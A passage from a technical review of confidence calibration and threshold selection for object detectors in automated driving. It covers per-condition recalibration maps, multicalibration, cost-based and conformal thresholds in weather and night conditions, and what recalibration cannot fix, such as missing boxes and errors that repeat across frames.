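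Detectors seem to differ in how much they need a correction for object size. *Beyond Classification* (2023) measured calibration by object size in two single-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, and found similar errors for small objects. For medium-sized objects, FCOS was better calibrated, although the two had the same average precision. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) tested a size-dependent correction on a wide range of detectors and found little change for two-stage designs, even with the most favourable settings. The gains also tended to be smaller for larger and more accurate models. But the paper measured these effects in mAP, which does not change if a correction improves calibration without reordering the scores.

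A size-dependent map also depends on the rule used to match boxes to objects. Zhang and Su examined infrared drone images in which a person covers 0.09% of the picture on average. They looked at boxes that had an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to account for them. Of those boxes, 83.8% were close enough to count as correct under a measure based on pixel distance, with a median centre error of 4.5 pixels. A map fitted with the usual IoU rule would lower the scores of small boxes, because that rule would label most of them false.

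Scores also depend heavily on factors other than size and position, such as contrast. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them onto high-contrast backgrounds. On average, the detector's scores were 0.15 higher than when the people were pasted onto other low-contrast backgrounds, and the reverse exchange lowered scores by 0.11. The samples were small (44 and 36 cases), but each person's pixels stayed the same. Software can calculate the contrast around a box while the vehicle is driving, so contrast could be another input to the map.

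### How simple maps compare with retraining

In the early 2020s, research on detector calibration focused on changing how detectors are trained, usually by adding a loss term that penalises miscalibrated scores. These papers generally reported that their methods outperformed temperature scaling. Kuzucu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the comparisons were unfair to temperature scaling in several ways.

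The first fault was that the earlier papers had fitted temperature scaling to images from a different dataset than the test images, which puts it at the disadvantage seen with Objects365. The second was that they measured calibration at a fixed threshold of 0.30. *Cal-DETR* did best at that threshold, but ordinary temperature scaling beat it at every other threshold. Poor training also distorted the results. On Cityscapes, the unmodified detector had a calibration error of 13.8% with the usual training settings and 2.9% when Kuzucu and colleagues trained it for longer on larger images. The error for *Cal-DETR* fell only from 8.4% to 4.0%, so it no longer had an advantage.

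They then tested their own maps, fitted only to clear images, on images from other conditions. The figures are average gaps, in per cent, between score and IoU for Deformable DETR and methods based on it.

| Method | Clear images | Artificially corrupted images | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.3 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| *Cal-DETR* | 21.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Logistic map | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
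| Isotonic map | 9.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |

An isotonic map fitted to clear-weather images removed almost half of the error in fog and left it hardly larger than in clear images, so a separate map for that fog would have added little. The same map removed less than a quarter of the error under the other corruptions, which include noise and blur, so a separate map could have helped much more there. On a set of everyday photographs from another source, isotonic regression made the error slightly worse, raising it from 16.4% to 17.2%. Engineers should therefore compare separate maps with one shared map before committing to the extra data that separate maps need. The fog was also simulated, which makes it weaker evidence than real fog, because real fog also changes the traffic and the light.

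Kuzucu and colleagues also found that a map does well only on the kind of calibration it was fitted for. On COCO, a logistic map fitted to right-or-wrong labels cut the ordinary calibration error from 12.8% to 0.9%, but it raised the error from 13.2% to 16.3% on a measure where the score should also reflect how well the box fits. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) argue in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that there is no single right definition of calibration and that the choice depends on the use.

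Later researchers have accepted the main result and looked for errors that no map can correct. Zhang and Su argue that training for calibration is worthwhile only if it fixes something that rescaling cannot, and they suggest the definition of a correct box. In their drone images, adding an IoU-based calibration term increased the error at every level of contrast. Replacing IoU with their pixel-based measure reduced the error, and an isotonic map fitted afterwards reduced it further. With the IoU-based detector, temperature scaling lowered the average error from 0.055 to 0.049 and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.047, but the difference between the two maps is well within the variation across their three training runs. The practical result of 2024 therefore still holds for an engineer who cannot retrain, and a simple map fitted to suitable data is a strong starting point.

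### Groups that overlap

A box can be both small and in the dark. Suppose the 1,000 boxes scored 0.8 in the day-and-night example divide by size as follows.

| | Small boxes correct | Large boxes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Day | 155 of 200 (77.5%) | 525 of 600 (87.5%) |

The night correction gives all 200 night boxes a score of 0.60, which is right on average, but small night boxes are now 15 points overconfident and large ones 15 points underconfident. These errors cancel in the night average, just as errors in the pooled data cancelled and hid the error at night.

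Four separate maps would solve the problem here, but separate maps are impractical for ten attributes and their 1,024 combinations. A cheaper answer is a single logistic map with one extra term for night and one for small boxes:

s′ = σ(az + b + c·night + d·small)

Here "night" and "small" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. Fitted to these boxes, the map gives 0.49 to small boxes at night, 0.71 to large boxes at night, 0.75 to small boxes by day and 0.88 to large boxes by day. Small boxes at night are still overconfident by 4 points, down from 15, because fewer of them are correct than the separate effects of darkness and size would predict. A third term for small boxes at night would remove the remaining error.

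*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proves that a regression of this type makes the average score match the share of correct outputs in every group that has its own term, even if the groups overlap. This guarantee holds on the data used for fitting and covers only the average over all scores in a group, so high scores could still be too high at night if low scores were too low.

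Multicalibration closes that gap by requiring calibration at each score level within every group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to prevent discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The paper showed that, for any collection of large groups, some predictor meets this requirement and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

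The standard algorithm finds the combination of group and score level with the largest error, shifts its scores to match the share of its predictions that are correct, and repeats. Detommaso and colleagues measure the error as the combination's share of all the data multiplied by the square of the gap between its score and the share correct. The table applies this rule to the example, with day, night, small and large as the four groups. It omits the rounding of scores that a practical version needs.

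| Round | Boxes shifted | Old score | New score | Mean squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.80 | | 0.1600 |
| 1 | Night | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.1520 |
| 2 | Large, scored 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.1486 |
| 3 | Small, scored 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.1464 |
| 4 | Large, scored 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.1441 |
| 5 | Small, scored 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.1440 |

After five rounds, every box has the right score for its combination of light and size, although "small at night" was never on the list of groups. The algorithm could correct small night boxes separately because only night boxes had a score of 0.60 after the first round. With a real detector, some daytime boxes would also score 0.60, making the two harder to separate. If engineers care about small boxes at night, they should list them as a group.

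A shift for one group can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps it, but the process must still end because each shift lowers the mean squared error. All the boxes in a chosen combination have the same score f. If ȳ is their share correct, the average of (y − f)² equals (ȳ − f)² plus the variance of y. Moving f to ȳ removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean squared error over all the boxes falls by the combination's share of the boxes multiplied by its squared gap. In round 1, it falls by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Because the error never rises, the algorithm cannot cycle through the same scores. The error also cannot be negative, so if engineers stop once no shift would lower it by at least 0.001, a starting error of 0.16 allows at most 160 rounds. The example would end after four. With rounding included, Detommaso and colleagues prove a limit of 4/α² rounds, where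 α is the tolerated error.

That tolerance needs care in a safety application. The rule weights each error by how common the group is, so scores for a rare group can be badly wrong and still pass. The original night weakness, a 20-point error on a fifth of the boxes, amounts to 0.008, so with α set to 0.01 the algorithm would stop before correcting it. If fog affects 0.5% of boxes, a 20-point error in fog amounts to 0.0002, and a tolerance of 0.01 permits an error of any size in a group that rare. Engineers should limit the gap within each condition, regardless of how often the condition occurs, and then check whether they have enough data to enforce that limit.

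The vehicle has no labels on the road, so it cannot rerun the search there. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the practical solution of saving every shift in a list and applying the shifts in order to each new prediction. The order matters because the third shift in the example applies to a small box only if the first has already moved its score to 0.60.

### When multicalibration has helped

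*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether multicalibration is worth the added complexity. It reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and compares the worst group's calibration error with the error after ordinary training or a simple recalibration map. Five of the datasets were tables of personal data, such as income or credit records, two were text and two were images.

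On tabular data, multicalibration gave no significant improvement for neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated in every group. It did help poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. Multicalibration also made some models worse. On a survey of medical spending, the standard algorithm raised a neural network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The reported results after correction are identical for all six kinds of model, probably because the selected setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the model. If so, the harm came more from how the data were divided than from the correction itself.

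Results were better for images and text. The standard multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, most clearly from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that detects cancer in microscope slides. Isotonic regression, which does not use group information, reduced it in four of the six. For one text model, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043 for multicalibration. For another, multicalibration did better, at 0.047 against 0.078, but accuracy fell by about two points.

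The algorithms were also hard to use. Hansen and colleagues found that many settings brought no improvement and that the best ones varied with the dataset and the model. Searching the settings took one to two hours for a typical table of 100,000 examples, and longer for images. Reusing the training data for the correction usually gave no benefit or did serious damage. They considered only groups that made up more than 0.5% of the data, because the algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. They advise trying isotonic regression or another simple map first and checking whether the result for the worst group is good enough.

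Research since then has mostly tried to reduce the need for data and tuning. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) includes a test on US census survey data about laptop computers, in which isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error of a tree-based model from 0.047 to 0.032, while logistic scaling raised it to 0.41. An increase that large suggests that the calibration map had the wrong shape or that the fitting went wrong, and it is a good reason to check every group after even a simple correction. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates the error from weak labels, which carry less information than full annotation. In its simulations, the uncertainty of the estimates fell with the square root of the sample size, so halving it took four times as many examples.

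The algorithm also has to sort scores into levels at every round, and each level needs enough examples in every group. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse an alternative by Tax and colleagues that gives a learner, such as a set of decision trees, the current score as an extra input for predicting a better one. It repeats this for several rounds and sorts the scores into levels only at the end. The paper's theorems establish how flexible the learner must be for the result to be multicalibrated, but not that the method needs less data. The standard method needs a sample that grows with about 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. The new method has a similar burden because its learner must be more flexible.

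Very little of this evidence comes from perception in vehicles. Hansen and colleagues used two image datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of microscope slides. In both, the model answers one yes-or-no question about a whole picture, so there are no missed objects, duplicate boxes or runs of similar frames from the same drive. The experiments on object detectors are closer to driving but used simpler corrections. Küppers and colleagues corrected by size and position, Kuzucu and colleagues corrected by class, and neither fitted separate maps for weather or light.

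For a road detector, it is sensible to fit one shared map first, then add terms for the known weaknesses and measure the remaining gap in each condition on held-out drives. Multicalibration is justified if a group's scores are still clearly wrong and the group has enough boxes to support another shift. In the example, the likely candidate is small boxes at night. With 100 of them, an observed share of 45% has a Wilson interval from 0.36 to 0.55, which excludes the 0.60 from the night-only correction but includes the 0.49 from the logistic map with two extra terms. With that much data, engineers would have no good reason to go beyond the logistic map.

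## Turning corrected scores into detection decisions

In the day and night example, correcting the night scores pushes all 200 night boxes, 120 of them real, below an operating threshold of 0.7, so the miss rate at night goes up even though the scores are more accurate.

The correction is right, but the old threshold of 0.7 no longer suits the scores. It had given acceptable results on raw scores. Calibrated scores are probabilities, so the same threshold now makes the system discard a box even if it is twice as likely to be real as false. Few engineers would choose that rule for pedestrians. They have to set the threshold again after correcting the scores, either by weighing misses against false alarms or by limiting the share of objects the system may miss.

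### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose that one missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, and that a box has a calibrated probability p of being real. Keeping the box causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Discarding it causes a miss with probability p, at an expected cost of λp. The system should keep the box when

1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

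With λ = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. The night boxes at 0.60 are far above it. Discarding them would prevent 80 false alarms but add 120 misses, which are as bad as 1,200 false alarms. A threshold of 0.7 on calibrated scores corresponds to a λ of 0.43, which means counting a missed pedestrian as less than half as bad as a false alarm.

Common ways of choosing a threshold also imply a value of λ, though engineers may not realise it. One is to maximise the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Taylor and colleagues calculated that this is equivalent to a λ of about 1.8 for their detection model. Maximising the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall, is equivalent to a λ of about 6.2.

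The rule is a special case of a formula in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which also counts the benefits of correct decisions. That formula gives the best decision in each case if the score equals the true probability and the costs are the same for everyone. Recalibration helps with the first condition. The second is only roughly true on the road, where braking hard in front of a lorry because of a false alarm is much worse than slowing slightly. If false alarms are more dangerous on ice, engineers have a good reason to use a smaller λ there, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

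### One threshold for every condition

The cost rule has no term for night or fog, so a box with a 20% chance of being a pedestrian has the same expected costs in any light, as long as λ is the same. Researchers on fairness in lending and criminal justice reached this result earlier. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that a single threshold gives the best outcome within every subgroup if the score is close to the true probability. In the census-data experiments in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), choosing a separate threshold for each group made little difference to ordinary models, because ordinary training tends to calibrate scores within groups.

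A single threshold on corrected scores is equivalent to a different threshold on raw scores in each condition. If λ = 10 and the correction in each condition multiplies the odds by a constant, as the offset map does, the corrected threshold of 0.091 corresponds to a raw threshold of 0.21 at night and 0.066 by day. The raw threshold is higher at night because the detector's raw scores are too high then. This runs against the natural idea of lowering the threshold at night to catch more people.

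The night threshold also depends heavily on the shape of the correction. If the temperature of 3.42 replaces the offset, a corrected score of 0.091 corresponds to a raw score of 0.0004. Taylor and colleagues discard boxes with raw scores below 0.001 before any other step, so the system would keep every box it received. Engineers therefore need many labelled boxes near the threshold they intend to use.

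Taylor and colleagues checked their own model this way and found an error in fog. Among boxes in foggy images with an estimated probability of about 9.1%, 17% were real. With λ = 10, the system would discard some boxes just below the threshold that it should keep. To correct this, they plan to test recalibrating the model separately for each condition.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the general objection that using miscalibrated scores amounts to applying the wrong thresholds. This objection applies to night scores that engineers may be tempted to leave too high, or raise further, because they worry about misses.

 

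If night boxes that are correct 60% of the time keep a score of 0.8, a threshold of 0.091 lets through night boxes whose true probability is as low as 0.036. The system then behaves as if λ were 27 at night and 10 by day. A larger λ at night may be reasonable, but engineers should state it explicitly so that reviewers can question it.

Inflated scores also cause errors in every other part of the system that treats them as probabilities. After three frames with a score of 0.8, a tracker that starts from even odds and treats successive frames as independent evidence would calculate a 98% probability that the object exists. With the correct score of 0.60, it would calculate 77%.

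### Limiting the share of missed objects

Safety requirements often take the form of a limit, such as missing at most 20% of objects, rather than a cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to turn such a limit into a threshold. For each of n labelled calibration images, let Lᵢ(τ) be the share of objects in image i that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. For a limit α, the method uses the highest threshold that satisfies

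(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next image, and assumes the worst case in which the system misses everything in it.

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the images' joint distribution. If engineers had labels for the new image, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average miss rate over all n + 1 images was at most α. Each image would be equally likely to be the new one, so the expected miss rate on the new image would equal that average. The real formula uses the highest possible miss rate for the new image, so its threshold is the same or lower. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the expected miss rate is also at most α.

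The method works with raw or corrected scores. Applying the same increasing map to every score changes the threshold but not which boxes the system keeps, except where the map creates ties.

The added 1 also sets a minimum number of calibration images. Even with no misses in those images, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the system cannot miss any object in them. With 999 images, the average miss rate in the calibration set can be as high as 0.9%. If too many objects never receive a box, the limit may be impossible to meet with any amount of data.

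The formula is slightly too cautious, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to use the leftover error allowance. The gain is small with large samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, when the losses vary smoothly, the expected error is at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit, which is about two percentage points with 100 images and 0.2 with 1,000.

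The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to medical images with a limit of 10%, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A manufacturer calibrates a system once and deploys it in thousands of vehicles, so an unlucky calibration set would affect all of them.

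The average is also taken over images, not people. If the system misses the only pedestrian in one image and none of the 19 in another, the average miss rate is 50%, although it missed only 5% of the pedestrians. A lone pedestrian on a dark road therefore counts for much more than one person in a crowd, which may or may not fit the purpose of the requirement.

Engineers also have to define a miss carefully. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to object detectors with a procedure called SeqCRC, which first sets the confidence threshold, then a margin around each box and a set of possible classes. The paper's main examples for the threshold compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so a box counts even if it lies far from any object.

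Taylor and colleagues found an example of the problem when they reproduced SeqCRC. The published software appeared to misplace boxes when it processed images of different sizes together. Average precision fell from 45.1 to 10.7 when they increased the batch size from one image to eight, but in a small test the threshold step kept almost the same number of boxes, 11.5 per image instead of 11.1. In their own weather experiments, they counted an object as found only if a box matched it.

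Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to satisfy on the road. A threshold fitted to clear days has no guarantee at night. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for such cases. For each calibration image, they measure the distance between its distribution and that of the new image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add the sum of these distances to α. With 1,000 images and a distance of only 0.001 for each, the bound rises by 1 and guarantees nothing. The actual miss rate may rise far less, but the method gives no way to calculate how much.

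### A separate limit for each condition

The simplest way to protect night driving is to apply the formula to night images alone. The guarantee then holds on average across night images, as long as the calibration images resemble what the vehicle encounters at night. Each condition needs its own minimum sample, so a 1% limit for four conditions requires at least 396 images, and considerably more to allow any misses.

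Separate calibration becomes awkward when conditions overlap, as night and rain do. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, let the threshold vary with the image. For night and rain it could take the form

τ(x) = θ₀ + θ₁·night + θ₂·rain

where "night" and "rain" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. To choose the constants, the method minimises a function whose slope for each image is the gap between that image's miss rate and α. At the minimum, the gaps add up to zero over all night images and again over all rainy ones, after an allowance for the new image. The expected miss rate is then at most α in each of these groups.

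The guarantee does not extend to combinations of groups, so rain at night could still exceed the limit unless engineers list it as its own group. The logistic map with separate terms for night and small boxes has the same limitation. Every group, even one that overlaps others, also needs at least 1/α − 1 images because of the allowance for the new image.

When engineers have no groups in mind, the method can learn features that predict how difficult an image is. Blot and colleagues tested this version with networks that mark the pixels belonging to an intestinal polyp or a fire. With a target recall of 90%, the adaptive threshold had about the same recall as a fixed one but higher precision, at 45.7% against 39.5% for polyps and 40.3% against 36.3% for fires. These results suggest that an adaptive threshold can avoid some false alarms, but the experiments did not cover named conditions or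 object detectors. The evidence on groups comes from a simulated regression problem, where the success rate in every group was between 88.6% and 91.3%, close to the 90% target.

### Weather thresholds on real images

Taylor and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each type of weather on a road detector, an unmodified YOLOv8x, with a miss limit of 20%. Their main bad-weather images came from DAWN, a collection of real traffic scenes, with 256 usable images in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in sandstorms and 203 in snow. They repeatedly split the images of each condition into random halves for calibration and testing, keeping near-duplicates in the same half. They also tested the thresholds on BDD100K.

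| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All conditions together | 25.1% | Not given |
| DAWN, each condition | Same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | Same condition | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

With the pooled threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 splits, so bad luck does not explain the failure. Separate thresholds met the limit in all four DAWN conditions. Their miss rates were also close to the average of about 19% that the formula allows with roughly 100 calibration images.

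At night, the system met the 20% limit on missed objects only by keeping 117 false boxes per image. The detector averaged about 153 boxes per image on the BDD100K training images before any useful threshold, so the system would be keeping most of what the detector produces. It probably has to keep so many because 11% to 18% of objects never receive a matching box. That leaves little room for further misses, so the system has to accept boxes with extremely low scores to find the last few objects.

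In another completed experiment, Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise a weighted error total, counting each miss as λ false alarms. Separate thresholds for each type of weather gave totals between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold, so they brought no real gain.

### Why a miss limit and a cost rule disagree

Separate thresholds were necessary to meet the miss limit but did not help reduce the cost. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a detector gives only three scores, all perfectly calibrated by day and at night, and there are 100 real objects in each condition.

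| Score | Day: real, false | Night: real, false | False alarms per real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80, 20 | 60, 15 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 15, 135 | 20, 180 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 5, 245 | 20, 980 | 49 |

With λ = 10, it is worth accepting up to ten false alarms to find one more object. The system should therefore keep the boxes scored 0.80 and 0.10 and discard those scored 0.02. The same threshold is best by day and at night because a given score indicates the same probability of a real object in both conditions. The system still misses more objects at night (20%, compared with 5% by day) because more of the real objects have low scores.

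Suppose a requirement limits misses to 10% in each condition. The day threshold already meets it. At night, the system must keep boxes with scores as low as 0.02, and boxes at that score add 49 false alarms for each extra object detected. That is almost five times the limit at λ = 10, so the total loss rises. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves a similar result for decisions about detaining defendants before trial. A single threshold is best without constraints, but equalizing false positive rates requires a different threshold for each group.

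The lack of a cost reduction also suggests that YOLOv8x's raw scores near the threshold had roughly the same meaning in each condition. If they had been much more exaggerated in one type of weather than in another, separate thresholds should have reduced the cost, as in the day and night example. This similarity agrees with the small differences between conditions that Mahin and colleagues measured for other YOLO models, but it may not hold for detectors whose calibration changes more with the weather.

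Engineers can use the two methods together by calculating how many false alarms a miss limit would cause before adopting it. A limit that causes 49 false alarms per object may be justified if the planner can easily check each one against radar. If every false alarm could trigger the brakes, driving more slowly at night may be the better way to protect pedestrians. Taylor and colleagues plan to build this comparison into their method. For each condition, they would find the smallest λ that meets the miss limit, then use the larger of that value and the user's own. They have not yet reported results for this step.

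### Using more information than the score

Boxes with the same score can differ in other ways, so Taylor and colleagues trained their probability model on 68 features of each box rather than on the score alone. They fitted it to 3.34 million boxes from BDD100K. Its average calibration error on the validation images was only 0.11 percentage points, but its estimates near the threshold were too low in DAWN's foggy images.

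Adding features from inside the detector reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K compared with a model that used only the score and the box's surroundings. On DAWN the difference was 0.5%. The planned evaluation includes the more important comparison, between the full model and a single score threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to choose a separate threshold for each image, but every version failed the tests they had specified in advance. They attribute to chance 87% to 91% of the apparent advantage of using an ideal threshold for each image.

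*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) combines uncertainty about an object's class with uncertainty about the edges of its box. Engineers set a limit on how many correct detections can be lost, such as 5%, and the method removes as many false detections as it can within that limit. At 5%, it removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI, a set of German driving images, and 38% on BDD100K. Lowering the limit to 2% roughly halved the number of false detections removed. The limit applies to the whole dataset, so losses at night could be well above 5%.

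Another option is to reject the whole image. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, had detectors reject an image if even their most confident detections were uncertain, and recalibrated the scores in accepted images. This worked well for recognising images that contained none of the objects the detector was trained to find. But the rejection threshold was set using images with all the labelled objects blanked out. The detector could therefore reject images of empty roads, and a vehicle that slowed down or called for help on every empty road would be of little use.

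## What changing a confidence score cannot repair

A correction for night can make a score of 0.6 mean a 60% chance that the detection is correct, and a new threshold can make good use of that score. Neither gives the vehicle any information that the network did not already supply. Even after a perfect correction, some objects have no box, some false boxes score higher than correct ones, and some errors persist over many frames or occur in several sensors at once.

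### Objects without a box

Recalibration only changes the scores of boxes the detector has produced, so it cannot recover a pedestrian who has no box. Lowering the threshold does not help either. In the night images of Taylor and colleagues, 11% to 18% of objects never received a matching box, so the miss rate could not fall below that share at any threshold or with any correction to the scores.

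A box can go missing at several points. The network may never produce it, or the software may discard it at the first cut-off because its raw score is below 0.001. Non-maximum suppression can also delete it. When two people walk side by side, their boxes may overlap so much that the software treats one box as a duplicate of the other. Engineers can loosen the cut-off or the overlap limit without retraining the network, but they then have to refit the correction because different boxes will reach it.

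The system can also draw a box around a person but assign it the wrong class. If "bicycle" boxes are often wrong at night, a correction might lower their score from 0.8 to 0.3. The lower score would show that the label is unreliable, but not that the object is a person. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) distinguish between uncertainty about whether the system has found every relevant object, about the class of each object, and about its position and speed. They note that in poor visibility, detection rates often drop below two thirds and classification accuracy easily falls below 90%. A corrected class score describes only the uncertainty about class, and only for objects that have a box.

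### The order of scores within a group

Suppose a detector at night gives a reflection in a shop window a raw score of 0.85 and a real pedestrian 0.70. Any strictly increasing correction still gives the reflection the higher score, so a threshold that keeps the pedestrian also keeps the reflection. Recalibration can help engineers choose a better balance between misses and false alarms at night, but it cannot reduce one without increasing the other.

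Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied this limit in classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. Let a be the accuracy over all inputs and c the coverage, which is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. An ideal ranking would place every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, so the best possible accuracy is

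1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The gap between this ideal and the actual accuracy measures how poorly the scores separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. For the 200 night boxes in the running example, a is 0.6, so an ideal ranking could keep 120 boxes, all correct. Because all 200 have the same score, the system could only pick 120 at random, and about 72 of those would be correct. The gap is 40 percentage points whether the shared score is 0.8 or 0.6.

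Some of that gap may be impossible to close. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to ambiguous inputs, networks too weak for the task, scores in the wrong order, small samples, imperfect training and changes in the data. If an image is too ambiguous to tell whether a dark shape is a person or a bush, no ranking can reliably put the people first.

Their experiments used three networks of different sizes to compare four ways of obtaining a confidence score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration over the ordinary score but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the network learns, slightly improved both calibration and the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because photographs on which the networks disagree get lower scores. None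 of these experiments used an object detector.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes, because the highest class probability depends on all the raw outputs. In a three-class example from Rabanser and Papernot, an input with outputs of −2, −3 and −3 has a top probability of 0.576, while one with 0, −0.1 and −3 has 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher. Such swaps need finely balanced outputs and bring little benefit. They cannot occur in detectors such as RetinaNet, where a single output determines the score for each class.

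Engineers can test whether the network contains information that its confidence scores leave out. They train a small second network on the first one's internal features to predict which answers are wrong, then compare its predictions with the original scores. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the second network predicted errors hardly any better than the scores did. Its advantage was large on CIFAR-100 and larger on photographs of car models, both with and without temperature scaling. It had little advantage over the averaged networks' scores on any of the three datasets.

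Rabanser and Papernot also link this test to multicalibration. They use a theorem that a second network can predict the errors better than the original scores do only if those scores are miscalibrated in some group that the network's features can describe. A large advantage for the second network is therefore a sign that engineers have not yet found all the groups that matter. The extra features that Taylor and colleagues tried for road detectors brought only small gains.

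Bad weather can also worsen the ranking. When Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and snow, the gap grew as the corruption became more severe. A map fitted to foggy images can restore calibration, but it leaves the boxes in the same poor order.

### Reordering boxes across groups

Separate maps can change the order of boxes from different groups. Suppose the running example has 200 daytime boxes scored 0.7, of which 75% are correct, in addition to the 1,000 boxes scored 0.8.

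| Boxes | Raw score | Corrected score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 by day | 0.80 | 0.85 | 680 |
| 200 by day | 0.70 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 200 at night | 0.80 | 0.60 | 120 |

If engineers can keep only 1,000 boxes, ranking by raw score keeps all the boxes scored 0.8, of which 800 are correct. Ranking by corrected score keeps the two daytime groups, of which 830 are correct. False alarms fall from 200 to 170, so the overall ranking is better. But the system now discards every night box, including 120 real objects, and the order within the night group has not changed.

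Reordering night boxes relative to other boxes has no effect during a night drive, because every box in the image belongs to the night group. A correction by box height can be more useful because one image usually contains both small and large boxes. It could move a large box scored 0.75 ahead of a small one scored 0.8.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A calibrated score does not give the probability that an error will recur in the next frame. Suppose that in 90% of encounters a detector misses the pedestrian in 2% of frames, and in the other 10% it misses the pedestrian in 82% of frames, perhaps because those people wear dark clothes on unlit roads. The average miss rate per frame is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%.

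| Misses in a row | If every frame is independent | With easy and hard encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

Five consecutive misses are about 3,700 times as common as the independent calculation predicts, because a miss is evidence that the encounter is a hard one. After a first miss, the chance of a second is 68%, and after two it is 82%. A safety estimate that multiplies the average miss rate by itself would greatly understate the risk of consecutive misses, even if that average came from millions of frames.

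Some of this dependence disappears if the vehicle can recognise the hard encounters. Engineers can then use a miss rate of 82% for those encounters. If nothing else links the frames, the chance of missing the person five times in a row is 0.82⁵, or 37%. Using separate rates for hard and easy encounters makes the estimate more accurate, but it does not make the vehicle miss the person less often.

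Repeated errors also make false boxes look more credible. If a tracker starts with even odds and treats n frames as independent, it calculates

odds that the object exists = s₁/(1 − s₁) × … × sₙ/(1 − sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the calibrated scores. This is the calculation behind the earlier figures of 98% for three frames at 0.8 and 77% for three at 0.6. Even 77% is too high if the frames repeat one error. When the same shadow produces the same box three times, the second and third frames add no evidence and the answer should stay at 0.6.

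Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that a detector produces a box scored 0.6 in 60% of frames when a person is there and in 40% when there is only a shadow. Suppose also that in half of all encounters the later frames simply repeat the first. The probability of three boxes in a row is then

person: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.408

shadow: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.232

The odds are 1.76 to 1, or a probability of 0.64. After ten boxes in a row, the probability is back to 0.60, because such a long run nearly always repeats the first frame. The formula that assumes independent frames gives 0.98 for the same ten frames.

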